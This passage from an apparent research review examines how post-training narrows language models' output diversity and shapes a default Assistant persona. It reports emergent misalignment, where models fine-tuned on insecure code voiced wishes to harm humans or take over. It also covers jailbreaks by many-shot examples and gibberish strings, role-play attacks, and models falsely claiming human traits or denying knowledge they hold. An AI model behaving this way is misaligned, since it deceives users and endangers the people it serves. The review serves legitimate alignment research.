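A model's average perplexity can also get worse while its predictions improve on many kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the specific kinds of text on which one model outperforms another, reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 points for Llama 2 7B Chat and by nearly 3 for a DPO-trained OLMo. Yet the chat version of Llama was better on 17 of the 26 kinds of text on which it and the base model clearly differed, including narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions. The base model was better at source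 attributions and archival formatting. Since average perplexity still rose, the chat version's losses must be large where they occur. The text on which it does worse resembles the page boilerplate that a base model mixes into its answers and an assistant leaves out.

These figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Comparable perplexity figures for the leading models of 2026 do not appear to be public, and outsiders could not produce them without the base versions. The closest recent evidence is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which measured how well models predict records of human behaviour rather than documents. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though by small margins (average effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.14). Over successive generations of Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, the base models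 improved at this task and their lead over the instruction-tuned versions grew, so the problem has not obviously gone away in newer models.

### Changed probabilities or lost knowledge?

Worse perplexity shows that a model's output probabilities have moved away from ordinary text, but not that the model has forgotten anything. In the worked example from the previous section, training at $\beta = 0.5$ cut the probability of "another question" from 0.30 to 0.02. On a quiz page that does continue with another question, the loss at that point would rise from about 1.2 to 3.9, even though the calculation changed only the model's preference among continuations.

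*A + B* treats lower perplexity as a sign of potentially better memorised knowledge. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this for assistants, because it found that perplexity reliably indicated subject expertise in base models but not in post-trained ones. Its own test uses the right answer's rank among the model's predictions instead of its exact probability. Across six pairs of base and post-trained models, the base model still generally did better on this test. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did worse in every subject after post-training, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B declined less and occasionally improved.

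Li and colleagues also checked how each model ranked possible next tokens, because a model's probabilities might become distorted while its ranking stays the same. They used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages where the model must predict the final word, and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 | Right at first guess | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
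| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The trained models also ranked possible next words differently, so sharper or flatter probabilities don't fully explain the loss. But the larger model's top-ranked word was still correct almost as often as before.

The best evidence for a lasting loss is a retraining experiment. Li and colleagues trained both the base models and the assistants further on text from the collections used in the perplexity test, and the assistants still had higher perplexity than the base models afterwards. This suggests that some ordinary next-token training doesn't quickly undo post-training, but not that the information is gone, because the base models started ahead and were trained further too. Li and colleagues say only that recovery is "not *trivial*". A better test would measure how much extra training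 an assistant needs to match the original base model.

Other evidence suggests that post-training mostly changes how often a model uses an ability it already has. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on school mathematics. The base model solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt, and a version trained to reason step by step solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved between 94% and 97%. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, also argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. Post-training may still make a model forget some rarely used facts, which neither perplexity nor a mathematics test would isolate.

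### More predictable to itself

Post-trained models predict their own writing much better than they predict human writing. Li and colleagues found that on its own text, an RLHF model gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. So the RLHF models were more confident than the base models only when continuing text they had written.

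To see the effect on whole answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 models 80 short prompts and drew 100 answers to each. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from only the most likely ones, whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. With the same share for both models, the base model's answers would have been far more varied, so they set it at 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model. This made the variety similar. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, 40% of the base model's four-token sequences were unique, compared with 45% of the RLHF model's.

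Even after this adjustment, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF model's answers. On average, a quarter of its answers to a prompt shared the same 25-token sequence, which is roughly a sentence. The model therefore repeated long phrases often, even though its short phrases varied.

Li and colleagues then lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences. In the RLHF model's answers, passages of at least 30 characters recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. They call these passages "anchor spans" and liken them to an outline. When they asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, for example, nearly all the RLHF model's answers followed the same outline. The base model's answers had no such structure.

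Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one from the internal activity of the 28th of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. The probes were right more often when the RLHF model was processing its own text than when the base model was processing its own. The researchers describe this as thinking ahead, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that the RLHF model's text is easier to predict. A probe would do well on repetitive text whether or not the network had planned it. Distinguishing planning from repetition would require altering the internal activity and seeing whether the later text changed.

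When the researchers swapped the texts, the base model's activity predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activity predicted the base model's. This suggests that the RLHF model writes mostly within a narrower part of what the base model already covered. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As training progressed, the base model assigned higher probability to the trained models' solutions, while the trained models assigned lower probability to the base model's original solutions, whether right or wrong. The trained models improved on problems the base model was already likely to solve and got worse on problems it had rarely solved.

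### Does acting require a predictable future self?

Li and colleagues argue that this narrowing is probably inevitable in any model that acts well. A prompt rarely fully determines what follows, so a base model samples from all the documents that might begin that way. One incoherent token can then derail the rest, because the model treats its own mistakes as part of the text to continue. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being a serious error, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

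Li and colleagues also draw on the theory of planning. Planning is pointless if chance alone determines what happens next, and an agent that can choose its next state will do at least as well as one with the same options but less control. A model that writes long answers therefore benefits from steering towards familiar passages after which it can predict its own behaviour. A model of ordinary text must instead preserve the uncertainty that real documents have. They conclude that a network of fixed capacity must trade one ability against the other.

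The argument gives an agent a good reason to make its own output predictable, but it doesn't show that the agent must get worse at predicting everyone else's. A chess player can always play the same opening and still forecast what other players would do. A language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so it could predict a narrow range of continuations in the assistant's turn and a broad range elsewhere. The finding that RLHF models become very certain only on their own text suggests they already do this to some extent.

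If limited capacity causes the trade-off, larger models should lose less. The LAMBADA results are mixed. The share of correct first guesses fell by nearly 12 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by only 1 point in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the average number of wrong guesses rose by about 2.4 in both.

A model can act well without settling on a single plan. It has to avoid bad outcomes, but it can choose freely among good ones, and the RLHF optimum leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers unchanged. Some narrowing is useful, though. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a claim, it serves users better by always answering "probably" than by answering "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time.

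*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can perform well and still write varied text, at least when the texts are short. The researchers trained versions of LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then compared RLHF with best-of-16, in which an SFT model writes 16 summaries and a reward model picks one. With GPT-4 as judge, best-of-16 beat RLHF. Its summaries of different posts were also at least as varied as the plain SFT model's on two of three measures. However, RLHF beat best-of-16 at following instructions, where answers are generally longer. The argument about predictable future selves concerns long answers, so it may still hold for those tasks.

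### Which training removes the variety?

A mistake helped spread the idea that RLHF narrows a model's output. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, concentrated its probability on a few outputs. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept answering that there is no one answer. Even after janus rewrote one of its sentences midway, it ended with the same closing line, word for word. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling, made the output nonsensical before making it more varied.

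The post originally blamed RLHF, but the author corrected it after learning that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples. In 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* replied with tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not strongly favor 97, and on some prompts its next-token probabilities were more spread out than a base model's. The reply suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's randomness close to the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

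Commenters pointed out that the reply had first used the wrong base model for comparison, and its author corrected this. A more serious objection was that measuring next-token randomness can miss sameness that readers notice. A model could end every story in a wedding party and still word each sentence in many ways. One commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, despite the figures.

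Later measurements support that objection. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording and variety of meaning in several versions of OLMo 3. In story writing, one version scored higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole outputs differently. The random-number test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model keeps writing the same story.

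Kirk and colleagues compared an RLHF model directly with the SFT model it started from, which gives cleaner evidence about RLHF. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF greatly reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning, though not on a measure of logical contradiction. The RLHF model also handled unfamiliar inputs better, especially the most unfamiliar instructions. On instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. RLHF in the strict sense can therefore reduce variety, but the clear evidence here comes only from summarization.

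In another experiment, strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and variety, although in theory it should bring back the SFT model's variety.

The training data can matter as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues followed versions of OLMo 3 that share a base model. The Think version learned from written-out reasoning produced by two other models. The Instruct version continued from Think's SFT stage with examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

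| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Think, nearly all the loss came from SFT, which is next-token prediction. A model can therefore become narrow without any reward, by learning to predict narrow text. But reward training may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that supplied Think's examples, was trained with reinforcement learning, so Think may have copied a narrowness that rewards had created. The comparison between Think and Instruct is also imperfect, because Instruct began from a Think model that had already lost variety.

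RL-Zero kept its variety but improved little at school mathematics or story writing, so it does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless. Its versions got 49% to 61% of the mathematics problems right at the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%. In story writing they beat the base model only about half the time, whereas Think and Instruct won over 97% of comparisons.

Some of the variety a model loses in training is only variety among wrong answers. To exclude this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so the model had become narrower, but on one set of programming problems only 38% remained. SFT also does not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave outputs either less or more varied than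 the target text, depending on the model and the data.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Human raters are another source of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 alongside Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to prefer answers that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data doesn't remove this "typicality bias", because a perfect reward model would learn it along with the raters' other preferences.

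The formula for $p^*$ shows how a mild taste for the familiar could have a large effect. Suppose that an answer's reward is its quality plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, where $\alpha$ measures the raters' bias. The optimum is then

$$p^*(a \mid q) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\text{quality}(q,a)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good but the reference model gives one twice the probability of the other, the odds between them after RLHF are $2^{1+\alpha/\beta}$ to 1. With a made-up bias of $\alpha = 0.2$ and the penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ that Kirk and colleagues used, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 32 to 1. RLHF would then reduce variety even if the algorithm worked perfectly.

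Verbalized Sampling tries to get around this by asking the model for a distribution instead of a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then using those probabilities to pick one at random. The probabilities may not be the important part, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking the model for all the answers, or slightly worse. In a test with GPT-4o that allowed up to 50 answers per question, asking for all the answers covered 90% of the possible answers, and asking for probabilities as well covered 84%.

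### Do different models converge on the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that variety is disappearing across models as well as within them. Its best-known example asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. The paper reports that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many different images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In a set of responses from the original researchers, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were highly concentrated, but not in two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics tested.

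Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them still passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell how unusual that excess is. The metaphor test compares models with one another and not with their base versions, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from that of similar pretraining data.

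Researchers disagree about whether users can get the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough, because suppressing the Think model's written reasoning didn't restore variety in its answers. But they didn't test a prompt that asks for different answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. Post-trained models can therefore still produce at least some of the alternatives, even if these rarely appear in repeated samples from an ordinary prompt.

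## Does training give the model one character, and how firmly?

A character has traits, opinions and knowledge that carry over from one answer to the next, so a model can give answers that sound alike without having a character. According to one popular account, a base model learns to imitate a huge number of characters, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default speaker. Experiments in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour everywhere and measurements inside open models both support this account. The measurements also suggest that a model shifts out of the Assistant character fairly easily.

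### Simulators and role play

Jacob Andreas set out part of the idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A writer's beliefs and goals affect what they write next, so a network that infers them from the text so far will predict the rest better. The network doesn't need beliefs or goals of its own to do this.

*Simulators*, a forum post by janus from the same year, compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things governed by those laws. Gravity has no goals, though creatures subject to it do. On this view, we can reasonably ask what a character wants, but the question makes little sense for the model.

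*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes chatbots as role-playing. One of its examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start, answers questions about it, and reveals it at the end. A model can play without having picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

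Suppose the answers so far in a game of twenty questions leave only a lion, a giraffe and an elephant. A person who picked the giraffe will always reveal the giraffe. A model might give the three animals probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so a random draw decides which one it reveals. Shanahan and his co-authors describe characters in the same way. At any point a conversation fits many possible speakers, and the model can continue as any of them until further text rules some out.

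Post-training might make the model name the lion every time by concentrating the probability on it, so a consistent answer is weak evidence that the model settled on an answer beforehand. A model that writes out its reasoning could record a choice there and follow it, provided the software keeps the reasoning in the text that the model reads.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic turned these ideas into an account of chat assistants, which they don't claim is original. In their account, pretraining teaches the network a probability distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about what an AI assistant might be like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer and lowering the probability of the others. One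 can then predict what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

This has the same Bayesian form as the formula for $p^*$, but it applies to characters instead of answers. That formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict how training on one question will change the answer to another. But if training changes which character is speaking, answers to unrelated questions should change too.

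In Marks and colleagues' account of persona selection, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single coherent character, and each conversation narrows that distribution further. They use this to explain why a model's safety training can fail when a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

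The blogger nostalgebraist is more sceptical that the character is coherent. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers never properly defined the Assistant, so the model has to fill in this fictional character from pretraining data and from post-training examples that describe different kinds of assistant.

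### Narrow training that spreads

The most striking evidence for persona selection is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The models then sometimes said, in conversations unrelated to code, that they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips a security flaw into somebody else's program may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so each training example makes the Assistant more likely to be such a character.

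Some invented numbers show how this would work:

| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing the flaw | Share after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 95% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Careless | 4% | 5% | 40% |
| Malicious | 1% | 20% | 40% |

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. All three characters would probably comply, so the example would hardly change their shares. Experiments support this. When researchers rewrote the training prompts to request insecure code, a method they call inoculation prompting, the model learned to write the same code without developing the broad misbehaviour. This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning merely teaches a model to copy bad outputs.

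Other results fit the same pattern. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. Another learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one when a prompt set the year to 1984, the year in which the first film takes place. Training on plain statements can also change behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

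In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory would have fitted just as well if the models trained on insecure code had stayed benign, since most people who write such code are poorly trained and very few are malicious. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, and that the right comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. The commenter rejected the first point but admitted that the bird names are harder to explain away.

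The invented numbers show why the two could differ. Suppose careless programmers wrote this kind of flaw 25% of the time and malicious ones 20%. The first example would still raise the malicious character's share, to about 15%. After thousands of examples, that share would be close to zero, because each one slightly favours the careless character. So the theory's prediction depends on figures that nobody measured in advance. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made before the results are known, which would be more convincing.

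Fine-tuning also does not seem to be literal Bayesian updating. If it were, thousands of similar examples should make one character almost certain. Yet the post's author notes that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in these models, though more common than before. Either fine-tuning changes the mixture much less than the arithmetic implies, or the dominant character is only occasionally malicious. Marks and colleagues also think equating fine-tuning with conditioning is somewhat too strong.

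These experiments fine-tuned models on fixed texts, so they provide little evidence about RLHF in the strict sense. They are about how a model generalises from examples, whichever stage of training the examples come from.

In another experiment, reported by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining corpus instead. Increasing the share of text about badly behaved AI systems made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more text about well-behaved systems made it behave better. This is stronger evidence that the Assistant inherits traits from pretraining, because the researchers varied the suspected cause directly.

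### Human self-descriptions and reused features

Chat assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Another Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues think the network fills in details of the Assistant from the human characters it learned in pretraining.

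The sugar example is weak evidence for this. Science writers routinely say "our ancestors", and supervised fine-tuning often uses answers that people wrote, so the phrase could easily come from post-training. The blazer example is better evidence, because it is hard to see why any developer would have rewarded or demonstrated such a claim.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features. One built from a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, which suggests that most features keep their meaning.

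Some of these features control the Assistant's behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2025) found one feature in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment that could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a network's activity for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and called them persona vectors. Both prompts and fine-tuning can move a model along these directions, so a request to play a part and a lasting change to the network seem to work through some of the same mechanisms.

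*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also claims to support persona selection, because probes detected emotional content as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. This adds little support, since a network that predicts novels and forum posts would have to represent emotion even if post-training built the Assistant from scratch.

Some features appear only after post-training, and one study put them at under 1% of the total. They often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers of the chat format. These are some of the Assistant's most distinctive habits, so a small share of features may still be important. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

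### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the Assistant's position relative to other characters. They tested three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They then used another model to classify each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all.

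The researchers then averaged the activity in the network's middle layer over the answers for each role. This gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those positions differ most.

The leading direction was almost the same in all three models: the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the models answered as the default Assistant, their activity was only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, at least 27% of the way in from either end.

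Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_k$ is the average when it fully plays role $k$. The further a reply's activity lies in the direction of $v$, the more Assistant-like the reply is by this measure.

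The leading direction may partly measure something simpler than character, such as how completely the model took on a role or the style in which it wrote. Some of the role averages came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, and bards and consultants write differently. All the directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chat.

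The comparison with a base model has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the trained version had written, repeated the analysis, and found that the main directions were nearly identical. The base model therefore distinguishes these texts in much the same way, but any good predictor has to keep track of style, so this doesn't show that the base model would have written them.

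Steering experiments provide better evidence that the axis affects who is speaking. In these experiments, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the network's activity while it writes. Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

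Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using axes from the trained versions. When steered towards the Assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" with more descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer of religious callings. So the base models already associated this direction with helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from such characters, and that post-training added further associations, such as being an AI.

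### How easily the Assistant slips

Lu and colleagues tested whether the models stayed in character by having three other AI systems play users in long conversations. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, without any deliberate attempt to break the models' training.

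Researchers call this persona drift, though the change is less gradual than "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and practical questions can bring it back.

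Distance from the Assistant end had a moderate correlation with harmful answers to a later question, but leaving that end didn't always lead to bad behaviour. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from it, yet the demon role produced more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also used software to move the model's activity back up to a threshold on the axis whenever it fell below. In the two models they report, this cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

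These findings support the idea that post-training gives the model a default speaker, drawn largely from characters the network had already learned, and holds it in place only loosely. The models studied were mid-sized and did not write out their reasoning, and the users were simulated.

*ContextEcho* (2026) covers more models, 23 from ten organisations, and tests long coding sessions. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. A single reminder largely restored their usual manner, but condensing the earlier part of the session into a summary did not reliably do so. This drift appears to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character, but they used conversations of at most 15 turns and measured internal activity instead of behaviour. *ContextEcho* also gave models sessions that other systems had written, so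 some of the drift may be imitation of that text. The study did not test all 23 models on their own sessions.

Another question is whether the Assistant disappears when a model plays a part. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared features in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, when it replied as itself, when it replied as an assigned character (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and when it wrote a story. In the middle layer studied, the role-playing replies shared 44 of the selected features with the Assistant's replies, while the stories shared only seven.

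Danilov and colleagues also looked for features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour when strengthened. Strengthening some of them made the model stop playing its character and comment on how it would play the part. In the middle and later layers, such features stayed partly active during role play but were inactive in stories. The model therefore seems to remain the Assistant when it plays an assigned character, but not when it writes a character in a story. The evidence is thin, because they found only five of these features in the middle layer and two in the later one. And since they studied a finished chat model, they can't tell whether post-training created the features.

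The study also found features that distinguish the detached Assistant from an immersed, theatrical mode. Strong emotion from the user could trigger this mode even without a request for role play. Gemma shifted into it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so over several turns. These results agree with Lu and colleagues' findings about which conversations move a model away from the Assistant, but suggest that the speed of the shift depends on the model.

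### Is the Assistant in charge?

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, answered "No", then took it back. Some near-gibberish strings can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think that in these cases the network is still trying to portray the Assistant, but badly. They compare the network to an author who believes that water boils at 50°C and passes the mistake on to a character.

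Explaining strange behaviour as a failed attempt at human-like behaviour is plausible for arithmetic slips, but it makes the persona selection theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is compatible with it, very little could count against it. A fair test would need some way to tell whether a model is portraying a character badly or not portraying one at all.

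Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe two extreme views. One compares the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view the network has its own goals, possibly quite alien, and could drop the mask. The other view compares the network to an operating system that runs characters, and only the characters can have goals. In the strictest version of this view, a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

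An experiment with an imaginary coin counts against that strictest version. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, which said the model would work out a dice probability if a coin landed heads and help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, Claude consistently favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

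The text was the user's, so the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking, and the coin gave no reason to expect heads. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. One could also say that the model predicts a world in which things go the Assistant's way, but that claim is testable only if someone specifies that world in advance.

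Other behaviour fits the operating-system view better. When researchers left out the usual chat markers and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. Nothing in the output suggested a hidden agent with its own goals. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

They also describe an intermediate view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. This affects what we can say the Assistant knows. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might give the user the same answer by switching to Bob for those questions. In the second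 case no character lies, though the system still withholds information it has stored.

### What would show that the Assistant is new?

Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour even when a network has no characters to borrow from. For example, networks that began with random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because that is an easier way to satisfy the training objective, but they accept that this may change as developers do more post-training.

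The evidence on how much post-training teaches is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. New skills alone wouldn't refute persona selection, because the network could learn that the Assistant has them. Lasting preferences or habits that nobody could trace to a character in the corpus would be a stronger challenge. Researchers could also switch off the features that appear only after post-training. If the Assistant's usual behaviour disappeared while the model could still portray other helpful people, post-training would have built something important.

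*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 response to Marks and colleagues, accepts persona selection as roughly true but argues that it leaves out much of what reasoning models do. For example, a model might draft an answer, write "wait", draft another, and eventually pick the best. This requires ways to avoid repetition and compare drafts, and neither is part of a character. Character still affects which drafts the model writes and which it picks. A kind character in a robot body wouldn't kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine. But reinforcement learning would improve this search for a better answer, and the post argues that this could eventually take the model well beyond any character in its pretraining data.

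Marks and colleagues say that persona selection didn't seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression they don't support with measurements. The internal evidence can't confirm it, because Lu and colleagues studied no model in a reasoning mode. A more direct test would repeat Lu and colleagues' work on a reasoning model and its base version, using text each model had written itself.

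## Can the trained model still speak for other people?

A model with a default character can still speak as someone else on request, but its perspective is limited in a stronger sense if it can't do this well. Researchers have tested whether models can give another person's opinions, write in that person's words, and leave out what that person wouldn't know.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the base model's side of this with a formula. The probability of a message $u$ in a context $c$ is a mixture over possible speakers $z$:

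$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)$$

Here $z$ stands for a speaker's traits, beliefs, mood and goals, and $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability of each speaker given the context. According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context.

Post-training could narrow the range of speakers a model portrays in two ways. If it changes only $p(z \mid c)$, the model rarely picks another speaker by default but can still portray one, and a good prompt should overcome that default. If it damages $p(u \mid c, z)$, the portrayal will be poor even when the prompt makes the speaker clear. A little further training helps to distinguish the two cases, because it should restore a skill the network still has but is unlikely to build one from nothing.

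### Opinions in surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center into a test with 1,498 multiple-choice questions. For each question they took the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters and compared them with the shares of Americans who chose each answer, overall and in 60 demographic groups. The score for a question with $N$ ordered answers is

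$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the smallest average distance, in steps along the scale, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

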